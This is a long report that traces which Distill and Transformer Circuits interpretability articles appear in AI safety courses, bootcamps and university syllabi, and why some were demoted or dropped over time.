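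Attribution graphs have the closest connection to a Transformer Circuits article, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Participants write code to calculate the gradients between features, which measure how much a small change in one feature would change another, and then remove the weaker connections to make the graph readable. They then switch to the circuit-tracer library, which makes it easier to change groups of features and observe the effect on the model's answer.

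The emergent misalignment exercises are mainly about behaviour, though they also use interpretability. They build on research by Soligo and Turner, who trained small models that show the effect so that others could study it with little compute. One task presents a failed attempt to steer a model by changing its activations and asks participants to explain what went wrong inside the model. Participants can test their explanations on the model itself, which a discussion group that only read about the failure could not do.

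ARENA now gives the older exercises less priority. It recommends building a transformer before any of the new sets, but describes the introduction to interpretability, which contains the induction-head exercise, only as useful preparation for some of them. ARENA used to tell learners to avoid coding assistants, because writing out the matrix multiplications by hand helps them understand attention. It now leans towards recommending that more people use language models to work through the material faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. Someone who follows this advice could finish the course without working out an induction head themselves.

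### Courses that reuse ARENA

ARENA's choices influence people outside its own programme. By September 2023 more than 300 people had joined its online group, and several organisers had asked about running similar programmes. One was ML4Good, a bootcamp that had recruited for a run in France in June 2022. McDougall and O'Rourke reported that ML4Good had asked to use parts of ARENA's material in its latest run. They didn't specify which parts, so their report doesn't show whether ML4Good assigned any particular article or included induction heads.

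Oxford's student group, OAISI, offered a two-week bootcamp for July 2025 based on a compressed version of ARENA's syllabus. Participants would build GPT-2 small, learn interpretability techniques and replicate one or two papers. The group wanted people who didn't yet know mechanistic interpretability. The bootcamp was a third as long as ARENA's 2023 program, so it must have left out a good deal of the material.

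Some groups also work through the exercises without an instructor. *ARENA*, a page by a member of one such group, dates from July 2024 or later and recommends five papers, including *A Mathematical Framework* and *Scaling Monosemanticity* but none from Distill. The recommendations may be the member's own, so they don't show what ARENA itself assigned.

### Hilton's curriculum and AI Safety 101

Hilton wrote his curriculum for people who know the basics of deep learning and want to work on aligning large language models. He expected most of them to find it hard without a mentor. In the interpretability chapter, he recommends *Zoom In* for its motivation and examples, although it studies an image classifier rather than a language model. He lists *Feature Visualization* and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* as optional. Hilton knew this research well, since he was lead author of *Understanding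 RL Vision*, a 2020 Distill article about a network that learned to play a video game.

ARENA drew on Hilton's curriculum, but the early exercises on BlueDot's page are all about transformers.

A chapter on vision in the textbook *AI Safety 101* makes the heaviest use of Distill. Salle and Segerie (2023) based the chapter on sessions they had taught in Paris using an adapted version of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Five of the nine papers it introduces come from Distill: *Feature Visualization*, *Activation Atlases*, *Zoom In*, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (part of *Thread: Circuits*) and *Understanding RL Vision*. It also briefly mentions *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and *Multimodal Neurons*, so seven of its twelve papers are Distill articles.

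Salle and Segerie planned a separate chapter on transformers, so we can't infer their opinion of Anthropic's articles from their absence in this one. Splitting the subject let them keep the image research together, whereas a fellowship with one interpretability session has to choose what to include. This chapter includes *Activation Atlases*, which is not in any known version of the BlueDot course. However, the chapter is a secondary introduction, so its readers could learn what an article found without reading it.

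All of these lists date from 2022 or later. It is unclear which Distill articles were on self-study lists in 2019 and 2020. Based on publication dates, a 2019 list could have included *Feature Visualization*, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and *Activation Atlases*, and a 2020 list could also have included *Zoom In*.

### Nanda's lists of 2022 and 2024

Nanda published an annotated list of his favourite interpretability papers in October 2022 and replaced it in July 2024 with *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*. Both lists are for people who want to get into the field and specify which parts of a paper to study and which to skim. He did not try to write a balanced survey, and in the second version he acknowledged a strong bias towards recent work and his own.

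The first list had seven entries from Distill and five from Transformer Circuits, plus a recommendation to read everything else Olah had written. The second had one from Distill and six from Transformer Circuits.

*Zoom In* was one of two papers in the top priority group of Nanda's 2022 list. He told readers to study all of it, because it was short and set out the way of thinking behind the field. He asked them to treat its claims as a starting point and consider what evidence would count for or against them. By 2024 he had dropped it, and *A Mathematical Framework*, the other paper from that group, was the only one under "Foundational Work".

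The articles on curve detectors were in the second priority group in 2022. Nanda called them a gold standard for their detail and rigour but warned that many of the techniques wouldn't work elsewhere. *Feature Visualization* was in the third group, with a warning that the method doesn't really transfer to language models. The rest of *Thread: Circuits* was also in the third group, and *Building Blocks* and *Understanding RL Vision* were in the fourth. None of these articles were on the list in 2024.

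*Multimodal Neurons* was the only Distill article Nanda kept. He moved it from the third group to a final section of bonus papers, which he considered worth knowing about but not essential. Both times he advised skimming it for the range of neurons. He thought that models which use language have an incentive to represent concepts independently of the type of input, and this connection to language may explain why he kept the article.

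The Transformer Circuits articles moved in different directions:

- *Toy Models of Superposition* went from the second priority group to the head of a new section on superposition.
- *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* went from the second group to the bonus section. Nanda thought that no important later work had properly built on it, and that *A Mathematical Framework* had already introduced the main idea.
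- *Softmax Linear Units*, about an attempt to make neurons easier to interpret, went from the third group to the bonus section. He recommended it mainly as a warning, because the researchers thought they had solved superposition and had in fact only hidden it.
- *Interpretable Bases*, a core reading on Ngo's late 2022 list, disappeared from the second group.
- *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity* were new, in a section of eight papers on sparse autoencoders.

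Nanda's instructions for the older papers hardly changed. For *A Mathematical Framework*, he recommended that readers study the overview, the residual stream, the QK and OV matrices, and induction heads. They can skip eigenvalues and tensor products, which he thought gave the least insight for the effort. In 2024 he added that readers should first be able to program a simple transformer. He also thought the paper somewhat overstates how completely anyone can understand tiny attention-only models.

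For *Toy Models*, he recommended reading the strategic overview and the first two sections closely. He thought the rest was fun but didn't obviously apply to real models. The anonymous *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* stops one section later, so an organiser short of time could reasonably cut section 3.

Nanda made an exception for *Towards Monosemanticity*, which he recommended reading in full. His main criticism was that it studied only a one-layer model, where it isn't very surprising that features are directions. He also recommended the case studies in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, but cautioned against concluding that steering a model requires a sparse autoencoder. Many people inferred this after Anthropic released a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper doesn't support the inference because it doesn't compare sparse autoencoders with steering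 methods that need fewer resources.

On both lists, Nanda valued *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* for causal tracing rather than for its editing method. In 2022 it was a contender for his favourite interpretability paper not by Olah, but he told readers to skim or skip the part on editing. In 2024 he explained that the method adds a new fact strongly enough to override the old one without removing it. After such an edit, a mention of the Louvre could make the model give the wrong birthplace for Barack Obama. BlueDot's 2023 page listed the paper as core reading.

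Nanda preferred code to papers for learning techniques. He recommended ARENA's tutorials on sparse autoencoders and on activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another to find out which parts of the model affect the answer. He suggested that reading his annotations might be about as good as skimming the papers, so a paper could be on his list without him expecting people to read it.

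In September 2025 he advised newcomers to spend no more than a month on the basics, covering many topics instead of perfecting one. The basics include programming a transformer from scratch, and he again recommended ARENA. He then advised doing small research projects of one to five days, followed by research sprints of one to two weeks, and continuing only with the best projects. In an earlier guide, he advised spending at least a third of the time on code and suggested *Zoom In* to people who didn't yet know what mechanistic interpretability was.

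Nanda reviewed the 2024 list about a year and a half after writing it and thought it had been useful but urgently needed an update. He had spent five to ten hours on it and considered that worthwhile even if the list was used for only a year. Organisers who copy from it should check newer research first, especially on sparse autoencoders, where he had expected understanding and best practice to change substantially within a year or two.

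Nanda dropped *Zoom In* and kept *A Mathematical Framework*. BlueDot's last Alignment course did the reverse, keeping *Zoom In* as core reading. Both choices make sense for their audiences. Nanda's readers hope to do research on language models and can take months over the material, whereas BlueDot's participants needed an introduction they could finish before the next session.

### Status of each article

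"Exercise" in the table means learners write code on the article's main subject, whether or not they read the article. The numbers under "Nanda 2022" are his priority groups, with 1 the highest, and "main" under "Nanda 2024" means any section except the bonus papers. A question mark means unknown, a dash means the article has no entry of its own, and an empty cell means the article came out later. ML4Good has no column because every entry would be unknown.

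| Article | MLAB | REMIX | Early ARENA | ARENA 2026 | Hilton | AI Safety 101 | Nanda 2022 | Nanda 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | exercise? | ? | ? | ? | optional | explained | 3 | – |
| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* | ? | ? | ? | ? | optional | mentioned | 4 | – |
| *Activation Atlases* | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | explained | – | – |
| *Zoom In* | ? | ? | ? | ? | recommended | explained | 1 | – |
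| *Thread: Circuits* | ? | comparison | ? | ? | ? | explained in part | 2 and 3 | – |
| *Understanding RL Vision* | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | explained | 4 | – |
| *Multimodal Neurons* | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | mentioned | 3 | bonus |
| *A Mathematical Framework* | ? | exercise | exercise | exercise | ? | – | 1 | main |
| *Induction Heads* | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | – | 2 | bonus |
| *Interpretable Bases* | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | – | 2 | – |
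| *Softmax Linear Units* | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | – | 3 | bonus |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | | ? | optional exercise | ? | ? | – | 2 | main |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | | | | exercise | ? | | | main |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | | | | ? | ? | | | main |
| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | | | | exercise | ? | | | |

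## University courses and faculty seminars

Two kinds of university course use articles from Distill and the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Courses on explainable machine learning teach ways to justify a model's outputs to people, such as doctors, who must decide whether to rely on them. Courses on AI safety or mechanistic interpretability focus more on how a network computes its outputs, and often on whether that knowledge could prevent harm.

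The explainability courses gave these articles little or no space. The other courses use more of them, but their instructors seldom choose the same ones. Three spring 2026 courses with full weekly schedules apparently assign six of the articles in total as core readings, and no article is core in more than one course.

The two kinds of course also use the word "feature" differently. In explainability, a feature is usually part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a patient's age, and feature attribution estimates how much each part contributed to a prediction. In *Zoom In*, a feature is something the network represents internally. Instructors who assign *Zoom In* after a unit on feature attribution can prevent confusion by explaining the difference.

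### Explainability courses, 2019 to 2023

In spring 2019, students in CS294-131, a deep learning seminar at UC Berkeley, could write a "Distill-like" literature review as their project. The course used Distill as a model for students' writing, whether or not they read its interpretability research.

Satyanarayan, one of Distill's editors, based an MIT lecture called *Model Interpretability* on three Distill articles: *Feature Visualization*, *Activation Atlases* and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which he had co-written. The lecture slides are undated but can't be older than March 2019, when *Activation Atlases* came out. The lecture was part of *6.S979*, a course on deployable machine learning, whose introductory slides give 70% of the grade to a project, 25% to scribing and 5% to class discussion. The slides don't show that students had to read the three articles.

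MIT's *Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks* (2020) is better evidence because it separates main from optional readings. This January practicum had seven sessions and room for 30 students. *Feature Visualization* was optional in session 3, on how networks represent data internally. The main readings were part of a survey of methods for analysing language models and two projects led by David Bau, one of the instructors. One of these projects, Network Dissection, starts with concepts that people have labelled in images and compares each neuron's activity with them, whereas feature visualization starts with a neuron.

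Session 2, on explaining predictions, had a main reading listed as "Sturmfels, Feature attribution". This is almost certainly *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, which Distill had published that month. The article is about integrated gradients, a method that compares an input *x* with a baseline *x′*, often a black image. If *f* is the model's score for a label, the attribution to input *i* is

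(*xᵢ* − *xᵢ′*) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*

The attributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), the whole difference between the two scores. But the first factor makes the result depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even if the model recognised a black cat by its colour. With any baseline, the method shows which pixels affected the score, but not how the layers in between computed it.

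Other courses from these years relied on textbooks, surveys and papers. In April 2020, Stanford University taught interpretability in CS335 with chapters from Christoph Molnar's textbook, a survey of explainable AI and well-known position papers. The University of Maine's *COS 598* (2021) included no Distill article in a full term of lectures on interpretable and explainable machine learning. Its instructor, Chaofan Chen, taught the technique behind *Feature Visualization* under the name activation maximization, using papers from 2009 and 2016. The 2009 paper was a technical report, so the course did not exclude work published outside journals and conferences.

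Chen also spent ten lectures on models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules, risk scores and systems that compare a new case with known examples. In one of the readings, Cynthia Rudin argues for using such models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. On this view, an image classifier that people can understand directly is more useful than a detailed account of the neurons in an opaque one.

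Harvard University's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), taught by Hima Lakkaraju and colleagues, covered mechanistic interpretability in one week, the eleventh of thirteen. The readings were *Zoom In*, *Interpretable Bases* and a paper on Tracr. The course spent two weeks on feature attribution, one on the methods and one on their failures.

Tracr goes well with *Interpretable Bases*, which compares a neural network to a compiled program. With Tracr, researchers write a short program and compile it into a transformer's weights, so they know exactly what the model computes and can check whether an interpretability method finds it.

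The two articles were 2 of Harvard's 49 main readings (4%). *Interpretable Bases* is an unusual choice, but it was also a core reading on Ngo's list from late 2022. That list also included *Zoom In* and the paper on AlphaZero's chess knowledge, which Harvard assigned in Week 13. Harvard's staff may have known of the list, although three shared titles don't prove it.

Harvard's course is more clearly connected to Maine's. The two descriptions share much of their wording, and the courses use the same three papers to discuss what interpretability means. One is probably based on an earlier version of the other, so they should not count as two independent decisions about Distill.

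### Toronto and Princeton

Roger Grosse taught CSC2547, a graduate course on AI alignment, at Toronto in winter 2024. He wrote in *About This Course* (2024) that, to his knowledge, this was only the fifth time anyone had taught the subject as a regular course at a major university. The first half covered idealised models of powerful AI systems, and the second covered practical techniques for language models, including mechanistic interpretability.

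Grosse wanted to use "NeurIPS-like research papers where possible" (NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference). He said much of the field had developed outside universities, and many of its basic ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that were hard to absorb or evaluate. He lectured on those topics himself. Students presented papers on robustness and mechanistic interpretability, which he thought the published literature covered well.

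This is the clearest preference any instructor states about the form of the readings. It doesn't rule out Anthropic's articles, since *Toy Models of Superposition* has experiments, equations and a discussion of related work, and so resembles a conference paper in most respects. Grosse's description mentions no specific interpretability papers, and the University of Toronto's *Past Courses* page lists the alignment course only once, so there is no second run to compare. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course for 2026–27, recommends Grosse's lecture notes from the alignment course.

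Princeton University's *COS 598A*, an AI safety seminar taught by Peter Henderson, covered mechanistic interpretability on 26 February 2025. Henderson's reading list for that day has 32 papers, seven of them from Distill and Transformer Circuits: *A Mathematical Framework*, *Toy Models*, *Towards Monosemanticity*, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, *Induction Heads*, *Softmax Linear Units* and *Multimodal Neurons*.

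These are the same seven articles that Nanda kept on his 2024 list, and they are arranged the same way. *A Mathematical Framework* is under "Foundational Work", *Toy Models* heads a section on superposition, and eight papers on sparse autoencoders follow. Princeton's main addition was *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review that came out after Nanda's list. The course's list is almost certainly copied from his, which would also explain why *Zoom In* is missing, since Nanda had dropped it.

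None of the seven was required in advance. Each week, two panels of students chose one or two papers each to debate, so the class discussed at most four of the 32, and an article became shared reading only if a panel picked it. One student presented the paper, two defended it and two criticised it, as if reviewing it for a conference. Critics who found the experiments unconvincing had to name the ones that were missing. The other students commented on the chosen papers beforehand and scored them before and after the debate. The format suits Anthropic's articles particularly well because no journal has reviewed them.

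Some seminars leave the choice of readings partly to students. In Columbia University's COMS 6975, John Hewitt reviews the mathematics of language models for three weeks, and doctoral students then present research papers. The reading list for such a course may change each time it runs, even if the instructor's opinion of the articles hasn't changed.

### Berkeley's reading group

UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) has three articles from Distill and Transformer Circuits among 19 core readings, and each has a session to itself:

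| Date | Week | Article | Readings in the week before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | 3 | *Zoom In* | Two papers comparing language models with brain activity |
| 17 April | 12 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | A theory of causal abstraction |
| 24 April | 13 | *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | *Towards Monosemanticity* |

Will Fithian, a statistician, organised the group with the philosopher Wes Holliday and the doctoral student Sean Richardson. According to UC Berkeley, some participants could earn two units of credit by attending regularly and completing a group project. In each 90-minute meeting, one member gave a 45-minute presentation before the discussion. This gave *Towards Monosemanticity* much more time than it gets in the anonymous spring 2025 curriculum, which allows 30 minutes to read it in a session with two other texts.

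The schedule was tentative, but it links to slides for the first three weeks, which is good evidence that someone presented *Zoom In*. For the two Anthropic articles, it shows only that the organisers planned to cover them.

The group started with selected sections of a review by Bereska and Gavves, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), which covers the field's methods, its possible benefits for safety and its risks. Two weeks later the organisers assigned *Zoom In*, which they called the "canonical introduction" to the subject. The following week they assigned two essays by Nanda that question the field's most ambitious goals.

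Participants then spent several weeks on ways to alter a model's behaviour by changing its internals, followed by two sessions on testing explanations. The first covered Redwood's causal scrubbing, and the other covered causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple account of a network correctly describes what causes its outputs.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it adds the first two and then adds the third. To test this, a researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, and again on 4, 5 and 6. They then repeat the first run, replacing the activations that supposedly hold the sum of the first two numbers with those from the second run. If the claim is right, the network should answer (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. If it still answers 6, the activations don't play the claimed role. One correct answer isn't enough, because the claim should hold for every pair of inputs.

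When participants reached *Towards Monosemanticity*, they already had a standard for judging its features. The organisers wanted them to ask when an intervention supports an explanation and when it is "merely a control knob", since activating a feature might reliably change what a model writes even if the feature's label misdescribes its normal role.

*Toy Models of Superposition* isn't on the list, and *Zoom In* discusses superposition only briefly, ten weeks before the session on sparse autoencoders. Participants may not see what problem the autoencoder solves unless the instructor explains superposition again in Week 12.

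### Two courses at Northeastern

Northeastern University offered two interpretability courses in spring 2026, and their reading lists share no Distill or Transformer Circuits articles. In Neural Mechanics, taught by David Bau, small teams study how language models represent a concept from another field, such as law or biology. Each team includes a doctoral student from outside computer science and tries to write a publishable paper.

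The schedule from Northeastern University (2026) has 25 readings on language models and interpretability in Weeks 1 to 9. Only one appears to be from Distill or Transformer Circuits. It is listed as "Superposition" in Week 2 and is probably *Toy Models*. Bau assigned it for a session on steering models through their activations, not as preparation for sparse autoencoders. The session on circuits came seven weeks later and used *Interpretability in the Wild* and two other papers, one on finding circuits automatically and one on whether circuits are faithful to the model.

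The Bau Lab's *Week 0* notes present causal mediation analysis, in which researchers intervene on parts of a network to find which ones are responsible for a behaviour. In an early example, Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures of bedrooms. They marked the pixels lit by a lamp in one picture, then regenerated it about 9,000 times, each time with a different neuron switched off. The neuron with the largest effect on the marked pixels also turned lamps on and off in other bedrooms.

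The notes highlight three studies that extend this approach to language models. The earliest is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which uses causal tracing. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 as the next word after "The Eiffel Tower is in". Researchers add noise to the numbers representing "Eiffel Tower", and the probability falls to 0.1. They repeat the noisy run but restore one activation from the original run. If the probability rises to 0.6, the effect of that activation is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. They do this for each layer and word to find where restoring an activation raises the probability most.

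Bau coauthored that paper, and researchers from his lab wrote the other two, which cover how models represent tasks and how they track characters' beliefs. The small share of Anthropic research may therefore reflect what Bau knows best. The notes also list sparse autoencoders among the core techniques for Weeks 2 to 8, but the final schedule has no session on them.

Byron Wallace's seminar covers more of the two publications. Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) is about making interpretability useful to people who build models and to experts who use them. Wallace starts with probing and activation patching, then moves on to circuits and features. The first part has 20 core readings, of which two are apparently from Transformer Circuits. He assigned each one with a paper from elsewhere:

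- On 26 January, *Induction Heads* came with a paper arguing that feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer between its attention layers, work like a memory that matches patterns to stored content. Students thus read about both main components of a transformer on the same day.
- On 28 January, "Extracting interpretable features", presumably *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came with a paper showing that sparse autoencoders can also interpret transformers with random weights.

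The second pairing raises a serious objection. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so if an autoencoder finds features in it that people can label, labels alone can't show that a trained model uses the features found in it. Some of the structure could come from the input text. The objection is weaker for features that change the model's behaviour in the expected way when someone activates them, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did.

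*Zoom In* was only a "bonus" reading in the 2 February session on circuits. The core readings were a paper on statistical tests for claims about circuits and one on whether circuits stay the same during training and in larger models. The second paper's question is closely related to *Zoom In*'s claim that similar circuits form in different networks.

Wallace also assigned roles for the discussion, with one student summarising the papers, another arguing for their strengths and a third criticising them. Like the Princeton debates, this gives students practice in reviewing research. Three class meetings later, everyone read two papers on how interpretability methods can mislead.

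### Stanford and Amsterdam

Stanford University's *Applied Physics 293 Explainable AI* combines the two traditions. Surya Ganguli's reading list is undated but includes papers from September 2025, so this version dates from then or later. It starts with reviews and models of the brain, then covers feature attribution, tracing predictions back to training examples, and discovering concepts, all of which Harvard's 2023 course also covers. Sections on transformers, sparse autoencoders, causal methods and circuits follow.

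Seven Transformer Circuits articles are on the list:

- *A Mathematical Framework* and *Induction Heads*, in the introduction to transformers
- *Toy Models*, *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in the section on sparse autoencoders
- *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in the section on circuits

*Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper to *Biology*, explains how to build attribution graphs. Distill's *Thread: Circuits* is listed first in the same section, so students can follow the subject from image classifiers to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but *Feature Visualization* is not listed.

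Ganguli placed two forum posts directly below *A Mathematical Framework*. One covers common confusions about induction heads. The other disputes the paper's description of one-layer transformers as sets of skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current word is B, predict C". An instructor who assigns the paper could use these posts to help students check their understanding.

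The list doesn't separate core from optional readings, and it is too long to finish in one term. It is more like a guide to the literature than a weekly syllabus, so its seven Transformer Circuits articles are weaker evidence than Berkeley's two.

Another Stanford course, CS221M, gives more evidence of the appeal of causal methods. It received more than 200 applications when it was first offered in spring 2026 (Stanford University, 2026). Thomas Icard and Atticus Geiger, who helped develop the theory of causal abstraction, taught it with two colleagues. The course description emphasises causal methods, and the only readings on the public schedule are for a session on automating them. Jack Lindsey, the first author of *Biology*, was due to give a guest lecture in May, so students could hear about attribution graphs without having an article to read.

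The University of Amsterdam's *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* (2025) was planned as a four-week project for January 2026. Students present papers in the first week. Groups then apply existing interpretability software to the same small model, trained on data from a simple environment such as a maze, and compare what they find. Because the instructor, Fausto Carcassi, knows the environment, he has some idea of what the model might have learned.

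Carcassi suggests *A Mathematical Framework* as a starting point for students who want to prepare. The paper is demanding for a course that requires only some Python and no technical knowledge of language models. Nanda advises people to program a simple transformer before reading it. The University of Utah's *CS 7930*, a seminar on mechanistic interpretability, requires a strong understanding of transformers. Amsterdam's students would probably get more from the paper after a short introduction to attention.

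### Peer review, surveys and causal methods

University instructors don't seem to avoid web articles. Berkeley assigned essays and the description of causal scrubbing from an online forum, and Bau assigned a blog post on the "logit lens", a way to read a model's developing prediction at each layer. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, is also not an ordinary journal paper, as it appeared in a series that Distill described as "an experimental format" for invited short articles and critical commentary. Peer review doesn't seem to decide what instructors assign, since *Multimodal Neurons* had three reviewers but no syllabus here lists it as core reading.

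The format of these articles may matter in practice. Ganguli links to a version of *Toy Models* laid out as a conventional paper. NEU-PSY 502, a Princeton course in neuroscience and psychology, includes a PDF of *Zoom In* by Olah and colleagues in the materials for its eleventh class. A PDF is easy to print and annotate, but students who read only that version miss the interactive diagrams that Distill was founded to publish.

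Surveys are common at the start of a course. The review by Bereska and Gavves is the Berkeley group's first reading and one of 13 review articles on Ganguli's list. Bau's first week includes a "Primer", probably a survey of how transformers work. These texts partly fill the introductory role that *Zoom In* has in a fellowship, but they summarise methods from many research groups.

The evidence is strongest for a preference for causal methods. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* is core reading at Berkeley and in both Northeastern courses, and no article from Distill or Transformer Circuits is as widely shared among the three. A guide to activation patching is core reading in two of them. The lecture page *Mechanistic Interpretability*, from a course on understanding language models, lists *A Mathematical Framework* as optional reading alongside papers on causal mediation, activation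 patching and causal scrubbing.

Stanford's instructors say they emphasise causal methods, and Berkeley's organisers want participants to judge mechanistic claims by causal criteria. This doesn't mean that they see causal methods as an alternative to Anthropic's research, since *Biology* depends on interventions, and so does much of the evidence about induction heads. Neither group says that it left out an article because its evidence was weak.

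Course headings are poor evidence of which articles students read. *Looking Back*, the closing slides of a Heidelberg University seminar from winter 2024–25, includes a topic called "Transformer Circuits". Its summary covers the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the heads involved in it and automated methods for finding circuits, so the heading may well not mean that the seminar assigned an article from Anthropic's site.

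### Status of each article

In the table, "choice" means students could pick the article for a debate, and "listed" means the list doesn't separate core from optional readings. "Core?" means the schedule has a shortened title that probably refers to the article. A question mark alone means unknown, a dash means absent, and an empty cell means the article came out after the course. Maine has no column because every entry would be a dash or empty. No course here has two dated lists to compare, so the table can't show that an instructor demoted or dropped an article.

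| Article | MIT practicum, 2020 | Harvard, 2023 | Princeton COS 598A, 2025 | Stanford AP 293, late 2025 or after | Amsterdam, 2026 | Berkeley, 2026 | Neural Mechanics, 2026 | Actionable Interpretability, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | optional | – | – | – | ? | – | – | – |
| *Feature Attribution Baselines* | core? | – | – | – | ? | – | – | – |
| *Zoom In* | | core | – | listed (in thread) | ? | core | – | optional |
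| *Thread: Circuits* | | – | – | listed | ? | – | – | – |
| *Multimodal Neurons* | | – | choice | – | ? | – | – | – |
| *A Mathematical Framework* | | – | choice | listed | optional | – | – | – |
| *Induction Heads* | | – | choice | listed | ? | – | – | core? |
| *Interpretable Bases* | | core | – | – | ? | – | – | – |
| *Softmax Linear Units* | | – | choice | – | ? | – | – | – |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | | – | choice | listed | ? | – | core? | – |
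| *Towards Monosemanticity* | | | choice | listed | ? | core | – | – |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | | | choice | listed | ? | – | – | core? |
| *Circuit Tracing* | | | | listed | ? | – | – | – |
| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | | | | listed | ? | core | – | – |

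## Why articles were demoted or dropped

BlueDot made most of the dated removals and gave no reason for any of them, so any explanation has to be inferred from which articles left, when they left and what replaced them. A few other compilers gave reasons. Nanda warned in 2022 that feature visualization doesn't really transfer to language models, and by 2024 he had taken the article off his list. The organisers at Harvard and MIT chose shorter texts because participants read them during the meeting. These statements are good evidence about those compilers' own lists, but much weaker evidence about BlueDot's.

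There are five plausible causes:

- Researchers' attention moved from image models to language models.
- The original articles were too long or too hard for a two-hour session.
- Secondary introductions, such as blog posts and videos that explain the research, took their place.
- Later research cast doubt on a method.
- Safety researchers changed their aim from reverse engineering networks to practical checks on models.

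In the table, "yes" means that the cause predicts the removal at about the time it happened. Several causes can fit the same removal.

| Removal | Language models | Length | Secondary introductions | Doubts | New aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot demotes *Feature Visualization*, 2023 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| BlueDot drops *Interpretable Bases*, 2023 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Nanda drops *Zoom In* and *Feature Visualization*, 2024 | yes | no | no | no | no |
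| BlueDot demotes *Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2024 or early 2025 | no | yes | yes | no | partly |
| BlueDot leaves *Zoom In* out of its new course, 2026 | partly | yes | partly | no | yes |

### The move to language models

Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that mechanistic interpretability focused on vision models from 2014 to 2020, and that Anthropic began applying it to language in 2021. If reading lists had followed this shift, they would have started dropping articles about image models in 2022, all at about the same time, and kept those about language models.

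A shift away from image models can't by itself explain the demotions in the AI Safety Fundamentals course. Ngo made *Feature Visualization* core reading in late 2022, nearly a year after Anthropic's first paper on transformers. BlueDot demoted *Feature Visualization* in 2023 but kept *Zoom In* as core reading until at least December 2025, although both are Distill articles that study the same image classifier and have Olah as first author. BlueDot also demoted *Towards Monosemanticity*, which studies a language model.

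A better, narrower explanation is that articles are dropped when their method doesn't work on language models. Feature visualization repeatedly changes every pixel of an image by a tiny amount. Text can't be changed this way, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". The main ideas in *Zoom In*, features and circuits, do apply to language models, and Anthropic was still using both in 2025. But this doesn't explain why BlueDot dropped *Interpretable Bases*, which is about neural networks in general.

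The explanation fits Nanda's lists best, because the only Distill article he kept, *Multimodal Neurons*, studies a model that handles text as well as images.

### Length and difficulty

If organisers dropped articles because of their length, the longest should have been dropped first, and courses with more time should have kept them. Self-study lists have no sessions to fit, so any changes to them should have had other causes.

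In 2023 BlueDot removed two short readings, *Feature Visualization* and *Interpretable Bases*, from the core and promoted the much longer *Toy Models*.

Length explains the next revision much better. BlueDot demoted *Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, two of the course's most demanding core readings ever, and kept the unit at two hours. Its "201" course had nearly twice as much time and included *Toy Models* as core reading. MIT's organisers probably moved *Toy Models* to further reading, and their programme now requires no background in AI.

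Organisers can also deal with a long article without removing it. The anonymous spring 2025 curriculum assigns *Toy Models* only up to the end of section 3, and the Harvard and MIT organisers recommended pausing halfway through to discuss it. An organiser who removes the paper probably has a reason besides its length, such as wanting the time for something else.

In 2026, *Zoom In* no longer fit into the introductory part of BlueDot's unit, but only because BlueDot had decided to spend so little time on the introduction.

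Nanda's readers had no such limit. He dropped *Zoom In*, which he had praised for being short, and kept *A Mathematical Framework*, one of the hardest papers on any of these lists.

### Secondary introductions

If an explainer replaced an article, the session should still cover the same subject, and the explainer should have been added in the same revision that demoted or dropped the article. The clearest case is *Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, which BlueDot demoted when it made Scott Alexander's post about them core reading. No explainer replaced *Feature Visualization* in 2023, when the new core readings were about linear probes and tests written by language models.

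BlueDot may have preferred Alexander's post because it takes less time to read. Carnegie Mellon's group allotted 25 minutes for the post, while the anonymous curriculum allots 60 minutes for the two papers and assigns only part of *Toy Models*. Using the post saves at least 35 minutes. In the revised unit, BlueDot added two texts on whether interpretability makes AI safer.

Replacement explains how BlueDot kept covering the subject, but not why it wanted a replacement, which was most likely because of length. Having an introduction wasn't enough to displace an original, since *Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability* and *Zoom In* were both core readings throughout the last Alignment course and the fast track. In 2026 the introduction was still core, but it was paired with a video instead of *Zoom In*.

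### Doubts about feature visualization

Organisers who lost confidence in a method would probably remove articles about it soon after critical research appeared. *Feature Visualization* is the most likely example. The main study of the method's reliability came out in June 2023, and BlueDot demoted the article at some point after the first quarter of that year.

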